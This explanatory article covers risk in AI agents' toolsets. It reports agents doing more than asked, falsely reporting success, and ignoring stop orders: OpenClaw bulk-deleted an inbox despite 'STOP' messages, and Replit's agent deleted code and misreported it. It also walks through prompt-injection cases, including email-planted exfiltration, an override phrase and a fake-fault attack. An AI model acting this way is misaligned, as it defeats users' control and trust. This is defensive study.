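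Removing a tool can also reduce risk by less than the tool's weight suggests. Removing `send_message` lowers the score by 19%, but if guests can see event notes, the agent still has two of its three ways to get text out.

### Does every added tool add a possible failure?

Weights aside, there is a simple argument that a longer list of actions always means more ways to fail. It has three premises:

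1. Every action does harm in some situation.
2. An agent that has an action available can come to call it in that situation.
3. Adding an action leaves the others callable.

Each distinct action enlarges the set of possible failures. Let *F*(*T*) be the set of harmful sequences of calls that an agent could make with toolset *T*. If *T′* adds one tool to *T*, the agent can still make every sequence it could make before, so *F*(*T*) is a subset of *F*(*T′*). If the new tool can do some harm that the old ones couldn't, *F*(*T′*) is strictly larger.

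The logic is sound, so any objection has to concern the premises or how much the conclusion matters.

**Every action does harm in some situation.** Even a tool that only reads, such as `get_thread`, can bring an outsider's instructions into the model's input, though it changes nothing in the mailbox. Google warns users in its setup guide for the Workspace servers about processing emails and documents from unverified sources, because hidden instructions could let an attacker "modify, steal, or delete your data". Reading is the first step in that harm, but the agent needs another tool to complete it.

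Some tools that only read can leak information on their own. A tool that fetches a web page can send private text out in the page's address, just as inserting a picture in Google Docs can. Repeated reads also cost money. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list "Denial of Cash", making an agent run up its owner's bill, among attackers' goals.

Harm is harder to find in a tool that returns the current time. A wrong time zone could make someone miss a meeting, so it's still true that any tool can cause harm in some situation, but only because one such situation is enough. A developer who treated the clock like `send_message` would waste effort.

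**An agent may end up calling any action available to it.** This is a reasonable assumption if only the model's judgement could prevent the call. Dehghantanha and Homayoun, like David C, tell operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

The premise fails when other software can refuse the call. For example, if the program that runs `send_message` rejects every address outside the company, the model can still request an email to a stranger, but the program won't send it. OWASP recommends this approach, in which the systems that receive the calls decide what to allow, rather than the model. The argument therefore applies only to operations that can pass such checks, which may be fewer than the list of tools suggests.

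**Adding an action leaves the others callable**, but developers often replace tools instead. OWASP gives the example of an application that has to write its output to a file. A developer could give it a shell, which runs any command on the computer, or a tool that only writes files. The count is one in both cases, but the shell can also delete the files, read passwords or download a program. Replacing the shell with five narrow tools would make the list five times as long and the attack surface much smaller. This doesn't refute the argument about additions, because the shell is gone and the old toolset is no longer a subset of the new one. But it shows that nobody can infer the size of the attack surface from the length of the list.

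Suppose the developer adds an undo tool, `restore_message`, which brings back deleted mail. The agent can still delete the wrong message, and now it can also restore one that the user wanted gone. This adds a possible failure but makes the worst one, deleting the wrong message, easy to repair, so most people would rightly want the tool.

### Possible, likely and costly

This conclusion covers only which failures are possible. Most developers also want to know how often failures will happen and how much harm they will do. The expected harm is the sum, over all possible failures, of each one's probability multiplied by the harm it would do. As the undo example shows, an extra tool can reduce that sum.

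Suppose an agent answers 1,000 emails a month and its only writing tool is `send_message`, so it has to send every reply it produces. Ten of its emails are wrong, and each costs the user $50 in time and embarrassment, or $500 in all. The developer then adds `create_draft`, and the agent saves a draft whenever a request is unclear. It now sends two wrong emails, which cost $100 in total, and saves twenty bad drafts, which cost $1 each to notice and delete. In this invented but plausible example, the number of failures rises from 10 to 22, while their total cost falls from $500 to $120.

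Averages like this are a poor guide to deliberate attacks. If an agent would misuse `delete_message` in one ordinary request in a million, its owner could reasonably ignore the risk. But an attacker who finds wording that triggers the deletion can use it deliberately and send it to every user of the product. It therefore makes sense in security to consider what is possible, even if it almost never happens by accident. Howard and colleagues considered it an advantage that their method doesn't require assigning probabilities to attacks.

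The argument is a good reason to remove tools that the task doesn't need, since they add possible failures and no benefit. It is a much weaker reason to remove a tool that the agent uses every day, or one that keeps the agent from using something more dangerous.

### Two tools for 2,500 endpoints

General-purpose tools are the hardest case for any count. In April, InfoQ (2026) reported that Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, had put more than 2,500 endpoints behind two tools. An endpoint is an address at which a program can request a particular operation, such as changing a firewall rule. Cloudflare's documentation confirms the figure. With one tool per endpoint, the server would have 2,594 tools.

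The two tools described in Carey's *Code Mode* each take a single argument, JavaScript that the model writes. Code passed to `search` finds matching endpoints in a machine-readable description of Cloudflare's whole interface, and code passed to `execute` calls them. In Carey's example, a user asks an agent to protect a website from an attack that floods it with traffic. The agent searches for the relevant endpoints, looks up the details of one, and then uses `execute` to read the site's existing protection rules, which it can then change. The whole process takes four tool calls.

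Under the weights from the ten-tool example, `search` might get a 2 and `execute` the maximum of 5. Cloudflare's server would then score 7 and the mailbox with its calendar 26, although the server can change where a company's web addresses lead. The server's score is too low because it counts `execute` as one operation, when `execute` should get the combined weight of every operation it can reach.

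One setting on Cloudflare's server multiplies the number of tools several hundredfold, while the agent can reach nearly the same operations with the same permissions. According to Glama's *Cloudflare MCP Server*, adding `codemode=false` to the server's address replaces the code tools with about 2,500 separate ones. The short list now has the code tools, a tool that searches the documentation and one that identifies the account. If anything, it allows more than the long list, because code can repeat an operation hundreds of times in one call before the model sees any result.

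Google's command-line program for Workspace once included an MCP server that offered between 200 and 400 tools. Version 0.5.0 added a compact mode with about 26, one for each service and one for discovering the rest (*github googleworkspace/cli v0.5.0*). The developers later removed the server because so many definitions filled up the model's input, according to Glama's *Google Workspace (GWS) MCP Server*, which describes a replacement with 67 selected tools. An agent that runs the program from a terminal still needs only one tool.

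The program also has no fixed list of commands to review. It builds them each time it runs, using Google's published catalogue of its interfaces. InfoQ's *Google Workspace CLI* (2026) explains that the program automatically picks up any endpoint Google adds. Carey describes the same behaviour at Cloudflare, where new products become available through `search` and `execute` with no new tool definitions. In both cases, the attack surface can grow without any change to the list of tools.

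Nobody has catalogued everything a shell can do. It runs any installed program with the rights of the account it uses, and it can usually install more. A browser needs only a few tools, such as opening a page, clicking and typing, but through them an agent can use every website where the user is signed in, including settings pages for which the company offers no tool. Google's public Gmail server can't create a forwarding rule, but an agent with a signed-in browser could create one in Gmail's settings. The browser's attack surface also includes almost every page the agent opens, as an entry point, and almost every form, as an exit point.

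Howard and colleagues call a component that runs data as a program an "eval function". In their terms, the familiar advice to turn off macros in documents means removing one. `execute` and the shell are eval functions for text that a model has written. The Windows score also undercounted eval functions. It added 1.0 for a mail program that could run Visual Basic scripts, the same as for one open network connection, even though Howard and colleagues note that such scripts could attack almost anything on the machine.

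### What general-purpose tools offer, and what they hide

Developers have good reasons to use tools that run code. Defining 2,594 separate tools would take about 1.17 million tokens, more than most models can read at once, while Cloudflare's two tools take about 1,000. Even without optional arguments, the full list would take 244,000. Carey adds that Cloudflare had tried separate servers for individual products, and that no hand-maintained collection could keep up with the whole interface. Code can also filter results before the model reads them. If an agent needs only the dates from a thousand records, the model doesn't have to read the other fields or any instructions hidden in them.

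General-purpose tools can also have firm limits. Cloudflare runs the model's code in a sandbox, a closed environment with no file system and, by default, no access to outside websites. The user chooses the agent's permissions when connecting, and Cloudflare refuses calls that exceed them. Google says the November release of its command-line program also limited sign-in to chosen scopes and included built-in user confirmations. An `execute` tool with a read-only token could destroy less than a single `delete_message` tool with full access to a mailbox.

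The user can loosen these limits, though. If a call fails because the agent lacks a permission, Cloudflare's server sends the agent's software a request to have the user sign in again with that permission added. A user who approves such requests without much thought will gradually give the agent access to more of the 2,500 endpoints, even though the list of tools stays the same.

The main objection is that general-purpose tools hide the attack surface from the people and programs that are supposed to control it. With separate tools, a developer can allow the one that lists firewall rules and block the one that deletes them. If both actions go through `execute`, a filter that sees only tool names has to allow both or neither. If the software asks for approval, the user has to decide whether to run some JavaScript, and few users can tell from the code what it will do to their website.

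OWASP accordingly advises developers to avoid open-ended tools "where possible" and use narrower ones. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* also recommends tools with minimal, specific functions. Cloudflare's design goes against this advice, but it is less risky than the shell in OWASP's example. Carey says that a shell brings "a much broader attack surface" than a sandbox. For an agent that manages an entire Cloudflare account, two general tools with carefully chosen permissions are a defensible choice. If the agent only updates one firewall rule, a tool that does only that is safer, and its definition takes up hardly any space.

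With a general-purpose tool, a reviewer has to count the operations behind it that the agent's permissions allow. Cloudflare's server makes this feasible because its `search` tool, which helps agents find endpoints, could also list every endpoint that deletes something. The reviewer could then compare that list with the token's permissions. The list would still miss some dangerous endpoints, such as one that can switch off a firewall by updating a setting. Shells and browsers have no list of operations to search.

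## Wrong calls that no attacker planted

An agent can misuse any of the ten example tools even when no attacker is involved. Users leave details out of their requests, tools have similar names, and an address book can contain two people called Ana. The table gives an example of each main mistake, from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Mistake | Example | What the user can do about it |
|---|---|---|
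| Success reported falsely | The calendar rejects a change, but the agent says the meeting has moved | Repeat the change, if the user finds out in time |
| Wrong tool | The user asks to archive a conversation and the agent calls `delete_message` | Restore it, if the tool only moved it to Trash |
| More than was asked | To make room on Thursday, the agent also deletes another meeting | Create the event again, though guests may have seen the cancellation |
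| Right call at the wrong time | The agent sends a client a quote before the user has approved the price | Send a correction |
| Wrong argument | The agent sends salary figures to another Ana, at a different company | Ask her to delete them |

This order holds only for these examples, because a user's chance of undoing a mistake depends more on the operation than on the kind of mistake. A wrong argument to `label_message` labels the wrong email, which takes seconds to fix.

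A false report is at the top because it can make the other mistakes permanent, even though it changes nothing in the calendar or mailbox. A user who believes the agent archived a message has no reason to look for it in Trash before Gmail erases it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes a 2025 case in which Replit's coding agent deleted a company's code base and then gave a false account of what had happened.

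Researchers have also recorded agents doing more than the user asked and skipping required steps. *TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a customer asked a shop's agent for a prepaid return label, and the agent tried to start the return itself. In a banking test, the agent had to unlock a sensitive tool before using it, but skipped that step when a customer asked to open an account.

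According to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. Mixing up these two could send a private reminder to a whole team.

### Whether agents notice their mistakes

Testing such mistakes on real accounts would be risky. ToolEmu, a 2023 project with 144 test cases, avoided that risk by having a language model imitate the tools, so an agent could make a dangerous call without affecting anyone. This makes unusual situations easy to test, but an imitated mailbox may not respond as a real one would.

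Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, studied what happens after an agent makes a mistake, even when its tools work. They cut off recorded runs partway, added a wrong call as the last step, and let the agent continue. They did this with 200 test cases and nine models, then compared how many tasks each model completed with and without the added mistake.

A wrong tool did fairly little damage to most models' performance. GPT-4o completed 84.2% of tasks without the mistake and 82.3% with it. A wrong argument value did more damage, especially to models with downloadable weights. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost only 0.1 points after a wrong tool but 13.0 after a wrong value. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2.5 lost 4.6 and 20.3 points, respectively.

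This is probably because a call to the wrong tool often returns something obviously irrelevant, while a wrong value can return a sensible answer to a different question. If an agent looks up the other Ana's meetings, it gets real meetings with real times. Xiong and colleagues found that agents tended to trust such responses and carry on. A larger model didn't help much with this. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost 13.6 points after a wrong value, nearly the same as the version ten times its size, although the larger model recovered much better from empty arguments.

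The paper somewhat overstates the problem. It says that mistakes in arguments reduced success by over 12% in most cases, but its figures show a fall of more than 12 points in only 8 of 27 combinations of model and mistake. None of those 8 involved GPT-4o or the other two proprietary models. However, a completion rate ignores side effects, so an agent that emailed the wrong Ana and then the right one could still count as having completed the task.

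Better tool definitions can prevent some of these mistakes. When the researchers removed the descriptions of arguments, the larger Qwen2.5 model's completion rate fell from 62.0% to 54.9%. Removing the descriptions of what the tools do lowered it only to 57.8%, perhaps because a model can often guess a tool's purpose from its name. Anthropic found in internal tests that adding sample calls to the definitions raised accuracy on complicated arguments from 72% to 90%.

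*MCP-Atlas* (2026) tested newer models than the 2025 study did, on tasks that involve several real MCP servers. The top three passed between 78.2% and 82.2% of the tasks. Some weak models failed mostly because of their tool calls, and often never called a tool. Across all models, though, *MCP-Atlas* classed nearly two thirds of the diagnosed failures as "cognitive". A model can therefore be good at making well-formed calls and still fail about one task in five, though most of these failures presumably leave work undone rather than destroy anything.

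### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent she ran on a Mac mini at home, to her main email inbox. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete" and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

Her real inbox contained far more mail, and the conversation grew longer than the model could read at once. OpenClaw then started compaction, which shortens the conversation so far to make room for more. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," Yue wrote. The agent began clearing out old mail in bulk.

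The programmer Simon Willison described a screenshot of the next few minutes of the conversation on his blog. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut down its processes there.

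Yue described all this in a post on X on 23 February, which had close to 10 million views by early March (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). Accounts of the damage differ. Ahmed quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who told a technology conference that the agent had "deleted her entire inbox". Windows Central reports hundreds of deleted emails. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* says the agent was "bulk-trashing and archiving" them, and the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* lists the case as an attempt to delete. If the Daily Star's wording is right, Yue could probably have recovered most of the mail.

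The agent's main mistake was to act too early. Yue wanted to know which emails to delete, but she hadn't approved any deletions. Weeks of success with the test inbox were little evidence about this risk, because that inbox was too small to trigger compaction. She said she had made a "rookie mistake" and become overconfident.

Compaction explains how the agent lost the instruction to wait, but not fully why it started deleting. Yue had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from OpenClaw's settings files. "Maybe I missed something, that's the part I haven't figured out yet," she wrote. Perhaps compaction kept the mentions of archiving and deleting but lost the fact that these were only suggestions. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) includes "deficiencies in context maintenance" among the threats that come from an agent's own flaws rather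 than from an attacker, and this case fits that description.

Afterwards the agent apologised and said it had saved a rule to its memory to "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute". Like the lost instruction, that rule is text that the model has to read and follow. If other software had held each deletion until Yue approved it, losing the instruction would have mattered much less.

### Whether longer tool lists cause more mistakes

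Anthropic's current documentation page *Tool search tool* says that Claude gets worse at choosing the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 tools. The Codex session, with 232 tools, is far above that range, and the ten-tool example is well below it.

Early experiments support the idea that models choose the wrong tool more often when they have more tools to choose from. *HumanMCP* (2026) gave three small models 500 requests each with lists of 10, 50 and 100 tools. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose correctly 98.4% of the time with 10 tools and 88.2% with 100, and the other two models' accuracy fell by about as much.

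Larger and newer models handle much longer tool lists, provided the extra tools are unrelated to the task. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven gateways, programs that combine the tools of several MCP servers for an agent. Four put every tool in the model's input, and the other three gave the model a few tools for finding the rest on demand.

The agents attempted 150 ordinary tasks in customer management, finance and travel. The researchers then added up to 1,500 tools from real servers, after filtering out any whose purpose overlapped with the task. These are the average percentages of tasks completed:

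| Unrelated tools added | GPT-5.1, full list | GPT-5.1, on demand | GPT-5.4, full list | GPT-5.4, on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.3 | 47.5 | 87.2 | 85.1 |
| 500 | 75.0 | 41.1 | 87.2 | 86.0 |
| 1,000 | 72.0 | 42.9 | 86.7 | 85.8 |
| 1,500 | 65.3 | 42.0 | 83.3 | 85.6 |

With the full list, 500 extra tools made no difference to GPT-5.4's success, while 1,500 reduced it by 3.9 points and GPT-5.1's by 10.0. The researchers ran each combination only once, and results varied a lot between gateways. With GPT-5.4, one full-list gateway lost 11.3 points at 1,500 tools while another gained 0.6, so a difference of two or three points in the table doesn't mean much. Token use rose far more clearly. With GPT-5.4 and the full list, each pass through the model took about 8,300 tokens with no extra tools and 233,300 with 1,500 added.

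Unrelated tools are an easy test, though, because an agent booking a flight is unlikely to choose a tool for editing music. Real toolsets often have several tools that could plausibly do the job. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (Gillespie and Perry, 2026) used the 584 tools of a working office assistant, which included both Gmail and Outlook for email and both Jira and Asana for managing projects.

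When a request named the tool, as in "send a Gmail", the models scored above 90% however many tools were listed. They did much worse on requests that didn't name it, such as "email the team about Monday's deadline". GPT-5.4 scored 58.2% on these with 51 tools and 42.1% with all 584, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 66.3% to 45.9%. The score is F1, which combines the share of chosen tools that were suitable with the share of suitable tools that the model chose. On 1,435 requests from real users, which contained typos and fragments, GPT-5.4 scored 27.9% with the full list.

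The problem would be smaller for a user than these numbers suggest. The longer list had an average of 3.2 suitable tools per request instead of 1.6, and a model that chose only one of them lost points even if the user would have been happy with the result. A better measure of wrong calls is the share of chosen tools that were suitable, which fell from 68% to 60% for GPT-5.4. Many of the mistakes also involved a general assistant taking a request that a specific tool should have handled, which is more likely to produce a poor answer than a deleted file.

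One experiment measured finished tasks and the other measured the choice of tools, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, GPT-5.4 did no worse with 500 unrelated tools, but clearly did worse with about as many overlapping ones. The similarity of the tools therefore probably matters more than their number. An agent with 40 distinct tools for one mailbox may make fewer wrong choices than one with 12 tools split between a work account and a private account.

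Kher and colleagues saw the same confusion in a list of 128 tools that they had deliberately made hard to tell apart. At steps where the right choice was one of five specific tools, such as the one for adding a gift message, GPT-5.4 chose the general `get_order_details` 36.4% of the time. That mistake does no damage by itself because it only reads an order, but starting a return when the customer wanted a label is worse.

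None of these experiments used the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2. The improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 suggests that unrelated tools will affect the newest models even less. There is less reason to expect this for overlapping tools, because Gillespie and Perry found that stronger models scored higher at first but declined in much the same way. For example, no model can tell from "email the team" alone whether the user meant the work account or the private one.

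### Tool search

Tool search keeps most definitions out of the model's input until the model needs them. In Anthropic's version, the developer still supplies every definition but marks most of them as deferred. At first Claude sees only a search tool and perhaps three to five frequently used tools. When it needs another tool, it searches the names, descriptions and arguments of the deferred ones. Anthropic's servers add the matching definitions to the conversation, up to five by default, and Claude calls one of them. To move the meeting with Ana, it might search for "calendar", receive the four calendar tools and continue as before.

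In a setup Anthropic describes with more than 50 tools, tool search cut the tokens used before the agent did any work from about 77,000 to about 8,700. Accuracy also improved in Anthropic's internal tests with large sets of tools, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Opus 4.5. The newer model gained less, but it also had fewer mistakes to correct. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tools or tasks in these tests, so the gains are hard to compare with other results.

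In independent experiments, too, models mostly did better with shorter lists of tools. When Gillespie and Perry gave GPT-5.4 only the 20 of their 584 tools closest in meaning to the request, its score rose from 42.1% to 52.5%, and its score on real users' requests rose from 27.9% to 44.4%. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, found that even five tools can be too many. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 87.1% of the time when it always saw five tools, and 93.1% of the time when a program adjusted the length of the list to the request, usually making it shorter.

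A search can also leave out the tool the agent needs. When Gillespie and Perry tried BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, GPT-5.4 scored 32.8%, worse than with the full list of tools. Office tools share too many words for keyword matching to work well. Anthropic offers BM25 as one of its two search methods, but its version may do better because Claude writes the query and can search again.

Giving a model a shorter list of tools helps only if the list contains the right one. In one of the tests by Kher and colleagues, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 82.4% of the time when it saw all 21 tools, 72.7% when it saw five chosen by how similar their descriptions were to the conversation, and 88.3% when it saw five chosen from records of past successful runs.

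Searching for tools is also an extra task, and weaker models can fail at it. In the table above, GPT-5.1 did much worse when it had to find tools on demand, even before the researchers added extra tools. With one gateway, it completed only 23.3% of tasks because it didn't follow the steps for finding tools and called tools that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 completed 86.7% with the same gateway.

An agent with enough tools has to load their definitions on demand in some form. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) tested an agent based on the model Qwen on ten tasks with 42, 200 and 2,000 tools. When given the full list of tools, the agent completed nine of the ten tasks at both 42 and 200 tools. At 2,000, the definitions no longer fitted into the model's input, and every task failed. An agent that wrote code to reach the tools, as with Cloudflare's server, still completed nine tasks at 2,000.

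None of this makes the attack surface smaller. Anthropic allows up to 10,000 deferred tools per request, and the agent can call any it finds. Deferring `delete_message` may reduce how often the agent calls it by mistake, but the agent can still delete the user's mail.

### Long runs

The length of the tool list affects how likely each call is to be wrong. The length of the run determines how many chances there are for a mistake. If every call has the same probability *p* of being wrong, and the calls are independent, the chance of at least one wrong call among *n* is:

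```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

Moving the meeting with Ana took three calls. If each call has a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake is about 3%. That chance rises to 39% for 50 calls and 63% for 100. To keep the risk in a 50-call run below 5%, the error rate would have to be about 0.1% per call.

A long list of tools can also affect a long run more directly, because the tool definitions and the conversation share the same limited input. If the definitions take up 100,000 tokens, the software has to compact the conversation sooner, which carries the risk seen in Yue's case.

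The formula is useful for a rough estimate, but agents' mistakes are rarely independent, because several calls often go wrong for the same reason. Suppose an agent misunderstands one request in a hundred so badly that all 50 calls are wrong, and makes no mistakes otherwise. Its average error rate is still 1% per call, but only 1% of its runs contain a mistake, rather than 39%. Yue's inbox was closer to this case, since a single lost instruction led to hundreds of unwanted changes.

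One mistake can also lead to others. Kher and colleagues tested agents with and without correcting each wrong choice before the agent continued. Without the corrections, the share of steps at which the agent had strayed from every recorded successful run roughly tripled. The error rate may also rise as a run gets longer and the conversation fills with old results.

However, an agent can often recover from a wrong call. In the same study, GPT-5.4 with all 128 tools chose the expected tool 57.2% of the time. If every unexpected choice had ruined the task, the agent would have completed 33% of requests that needed two calls and 19% of those that needed three. The requests needed between two and three calls on average, yet the agent completed 58.2% of them when it worked on its own. Some of its unexpected choices were valid calls in a different order, and it had up to 20 steps to finish each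 request.

Extra steps help an agent recover from a wrong call only if the call did no lasting harm. An agent that opens the wrong conversation can open another, but it can't take back an email it sent to the wrong Ana.

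## Calls planted by text the agent reads

An attacker can also cause wrong calls through prompt injection. The attacker needs only the user's email address to reach an agent connected to a mailbox.

### From an email to a call

Suppose the user asks the agent with the ten example tools, "Is there anything urgent in my inbox?" A stranger has sent an email with hidden instructions to find bank statements and forward them. If the attack works, the ordinary loop carries it out:

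1. The model calls `search_threads` and `get_thread` to read the new mail.
2. The mail server returns the stranger's email with the others.
3. The software adds all of it to the model's input and runs the model again.
4. The model treats the stranger's text as part of its task and searches for bank statements.
5. The software runs that search with the user's token and returns the statements.
6. The model calls `send_message` with the stranger's address, and the mail service accepts the call because the user is allowed to send mail.
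7. The model tells the user which emails are urgent.

The agent does what the user asked until step 4, and the user may still get a good answer at the end.

The attack works only if the agent reads the email, the model follows its instructions, and the agent has tools and permissions that can do what the attacker wants. The email can sit in the mailbox until a request leads the agent to read it, so the attacker doesn't need to time the attack.

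Here is what each example tool offers an attacker:

| Tool | Role | What an attacker could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| `search_threads` | Entry point | Put text in a subject or opening line; find private mail |
| `get_thread` | Entry point | Put text anywhere in an email; read private mail |
| `list_events` | Entry point | Put text in an invitation; learn where the user will be |
| `send_message` | Exit point | Send private text out, or send a scam to the user's contacts |
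| `create_event` | Exit point if guests see the notes | Invite an outside address and put private text in the notes |
| `update_event` | Exit point if guests see the notes | Add an outside address to an existing meeting |
| `create_draft` | Neither | Leave a false draft that the user may send |
| `label_message` | Neither | Move a security warning out of the inbox, if it accepts system labels |
| `delete_message` | Neither | Delete that warning |
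| `delete_event` | Neither | Cancel a meeting |

An attack like the one above uses the three entry points twice, first to bring in the stranger's text and then to collect the private text the stranger wants.

Some attacks need no second tool, so an agent that can only read mail is vulnerable to them too. If the planted text makes the agent tell the user that a bill is overdue and give a false payment address, the user may send money there.

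### Gemini's invitations and ShadowLeak

Two cases from 2025 show this path in widely used products. In August, security researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair published *Invitation Is All You Need*, about attacks on Google's assistant Gemini. They sent the victim a calendar invitation or an email with planted text. When the victim later asked Gemini about upcoming events, it read the planted text along with the rest of the calendar.

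The result depended on which tools Gemini could call. In different demonstrations, it deleted events, started a video call, and opened a web page that revealed the victim's approximate location. It also operated a boiler, lights, and window shutters through Google's smart-home service, so an invitation in one application led to actions in another.

The researchers had reported the attacks to Google in February. Before they published, Google added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and programs that look for planted instructions. These measures make the attacks harder, but Gemini still has to read invitations from other people to be useful with a calendar.

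ShadowLeak, which the security company Radware disclosed in September 2025, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, in which the agent works through many sources to write a report. Users could connect the agent to Gmail. The attacker sent an email with instructions the recipient couldn't see. When the user asked for research on their inbox, the agent read the email, collected personal details from other messages, and sent them out by including them in the address of a web page it opened.

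The data therefore left through the browsing tool, so taking away the agent's permission to send mail would not have stopped this attack. The request also came from OpenAI's own machines, so a company monitoring its employees' computers and network would not have seen the data leave. Radware reported the problem in June, and OpenAI had fixed it by early September.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that attackers could use to take data without any action by the user.

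### How the cases multiply

These demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not how often attacks work across different tools. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure that rate in *InjecAgent*. They searched 330 simulated tools from an earlier research project for those whose results could contain text written by an outsider, such as product reviews, shared notes and emails. They found 17 and wrote one user request for each.

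Each of the 62 attacker instructions was aimed at a different tool. Thirty called for direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a door, and 32 called for stealing data and emailing it to the attacker. Each instruction could appear in the results of any of the 17 tools, which gave 17 × 62 = 1,054 test cases.

An eighteenth tool that outsiders can write to would have added 62 cases, while one more tool to attack would have added only 17. The ten-tool example has three entry points and seven tools that change something, which makes 21 pairs. A new tool for reading shared documents would add seven pairs, and a new tool for deleting labels would add three. By this count, a tool that only reads can enlarge the attack surface more than one that deletes.

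The 1,054 cases are opportunities for attack, though, and many of them share one weakness, so they do not amount to that many separate vulnerabilities. A model that ignores instructions in emails, for example, will probably ignore them in product reviews as well.

Zhan and colleagues began each test after the agent had received the planted text. A direct attack succeeded if the agent's next call was the harmful one. A theft counted only if the agent both fetched the data and sent it to the attacker. The researchers excluded responses that made no sense.

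The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time against a GPT-4 agent that used tools by following written instructions. The rate rose to 47.0% when each attack began with a stock phrase telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions. Against the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to call tools, the rate was 6.6% without the phrase and 7.1% with it. Against Claude 2, the phrase lowered the rate from 11.4% to 3.4%, perhaps because it made the attack easier to recognize.

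In the theft cases, the GPT-4 agent that followed written instructions fetched the private data 32.7% of the time. Once it had the data, it sent the data to the attacker 97.7% of the time. The model gave some protection at the first call but almost none at the second, which is a good reason to have other software check calls that send data out.

### AgentDojo

*InjecAgent* checked the agent's next call or two but not whether it still did its job, so an agent that refused every request would get a perfect security score. *AgentDojo*, published by Debenedetti and colleagues, also in 2024, measured both security and task completion. It has agents work through 97 user tasks from start to finish across four simulated settings.

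| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |

The workspace tools cover email, a calendar and stored files, much like the example toolset with a document service added. Each setting pairs every user task with every attacker goal, for a total of 629 security cases. The attacker's text appears where the agent will come across it during the task.

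Afterwards, ordinary code inspects the simulated mailbox, calendar or bank account. It checks whether the agent did what the user wanted and, separately, whether it did what the attacker wanted. This gives three scores: the share of tasks the agent completes with no attack, the share it completes correctly under attack, and the share of attacks that reach their goal. The last two can vary independently. An agent might forward the user's mail to a stranger and still write the summary the user asked for, or the attack might fail but still keep the agent from finishing the summary.

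### Real email agents

In *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), a study since updated with 2026 models, Wu, Nan and colleagues attacked working email agents through real mail services. A simulated mailbox leaves out much of what happens in a real one. The researchers owned all the accounts, and the private messages in them were invented.

The first part of the study used agents built with four common software frameworks and six models. Three were American (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2) and three Chinese (GLM-4.6, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2). The researchers made 20 attempts for each combination of model and aim, or 480 in all. To decide whether an attack had worked, they mostly looked at what had happened in the mailboxes:

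| Attacker's aim | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Steal private mail | A particular sensitive email arrives in the attacker's inbox | 76.7% |
| Send phishing emails | A chosen contact receives one from the victim's account | 67.5% |
| Mislead the user | The agent's answer matches the attacker's false text | 79.2% |
| Disrupt the mailbox | Ten or more new drafts appear, or chosen emails disappear | 70.8% |

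Overall, 353 of the 480 attacks succeeded, or 73.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted best, at 57.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 worst, at 85.0%.

Four standard versions of the older attack, in which the email simply tells the agent to do something else, succeeded only 4.6% to 8.1% of the time against the same agents. The best existing method for automatically refining an attack succeeded 33.1% of the time. A developer who tested only against the standard versions would have thought the agent fairly safe.

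The new attack works better because it lets the agent keep working on the user's request. It makes the mailbox appear to have a technical fault, and makes the attacker's action look like the repair the agent has to carry out before it can continue. Wu and colleagues read the models' visible reasoning in all 353 successful attacks and found this pattern every time. Four popular spam and phishing detectors each flagged only 5% to 9% of the emails.

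For the second part, the researchers tested 63 email applications from GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and software. They ran each application on Gmail with each of the six models and tried only to steal private mail. They eventually obtained the target email from all 378 combinations, after 1.84 attempts on average. In tests with GPT-5.2 on ten mail services, including Outlook and Yahoo, the average was 1.89.

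All 63 applications were hijacked at least once. In the Gmail tests, 378 of 696 attempts succeeded, or about 54%, which is still very high for an attack that requires only one email. The sample comes from public software collections, so the result doesn't carry over directly to assistants such as Gemini or ChatGPT, whose makers run their own defences.

Fifty-seven of the 63 applications acted without asking the user to confirm each step. Wu and colleagues informed 67 vendors, including those of the four frameworks, and 22 acknowledged the risk. The flaws were still unfixed when the paper appeared, so it doesn't name the affected products.

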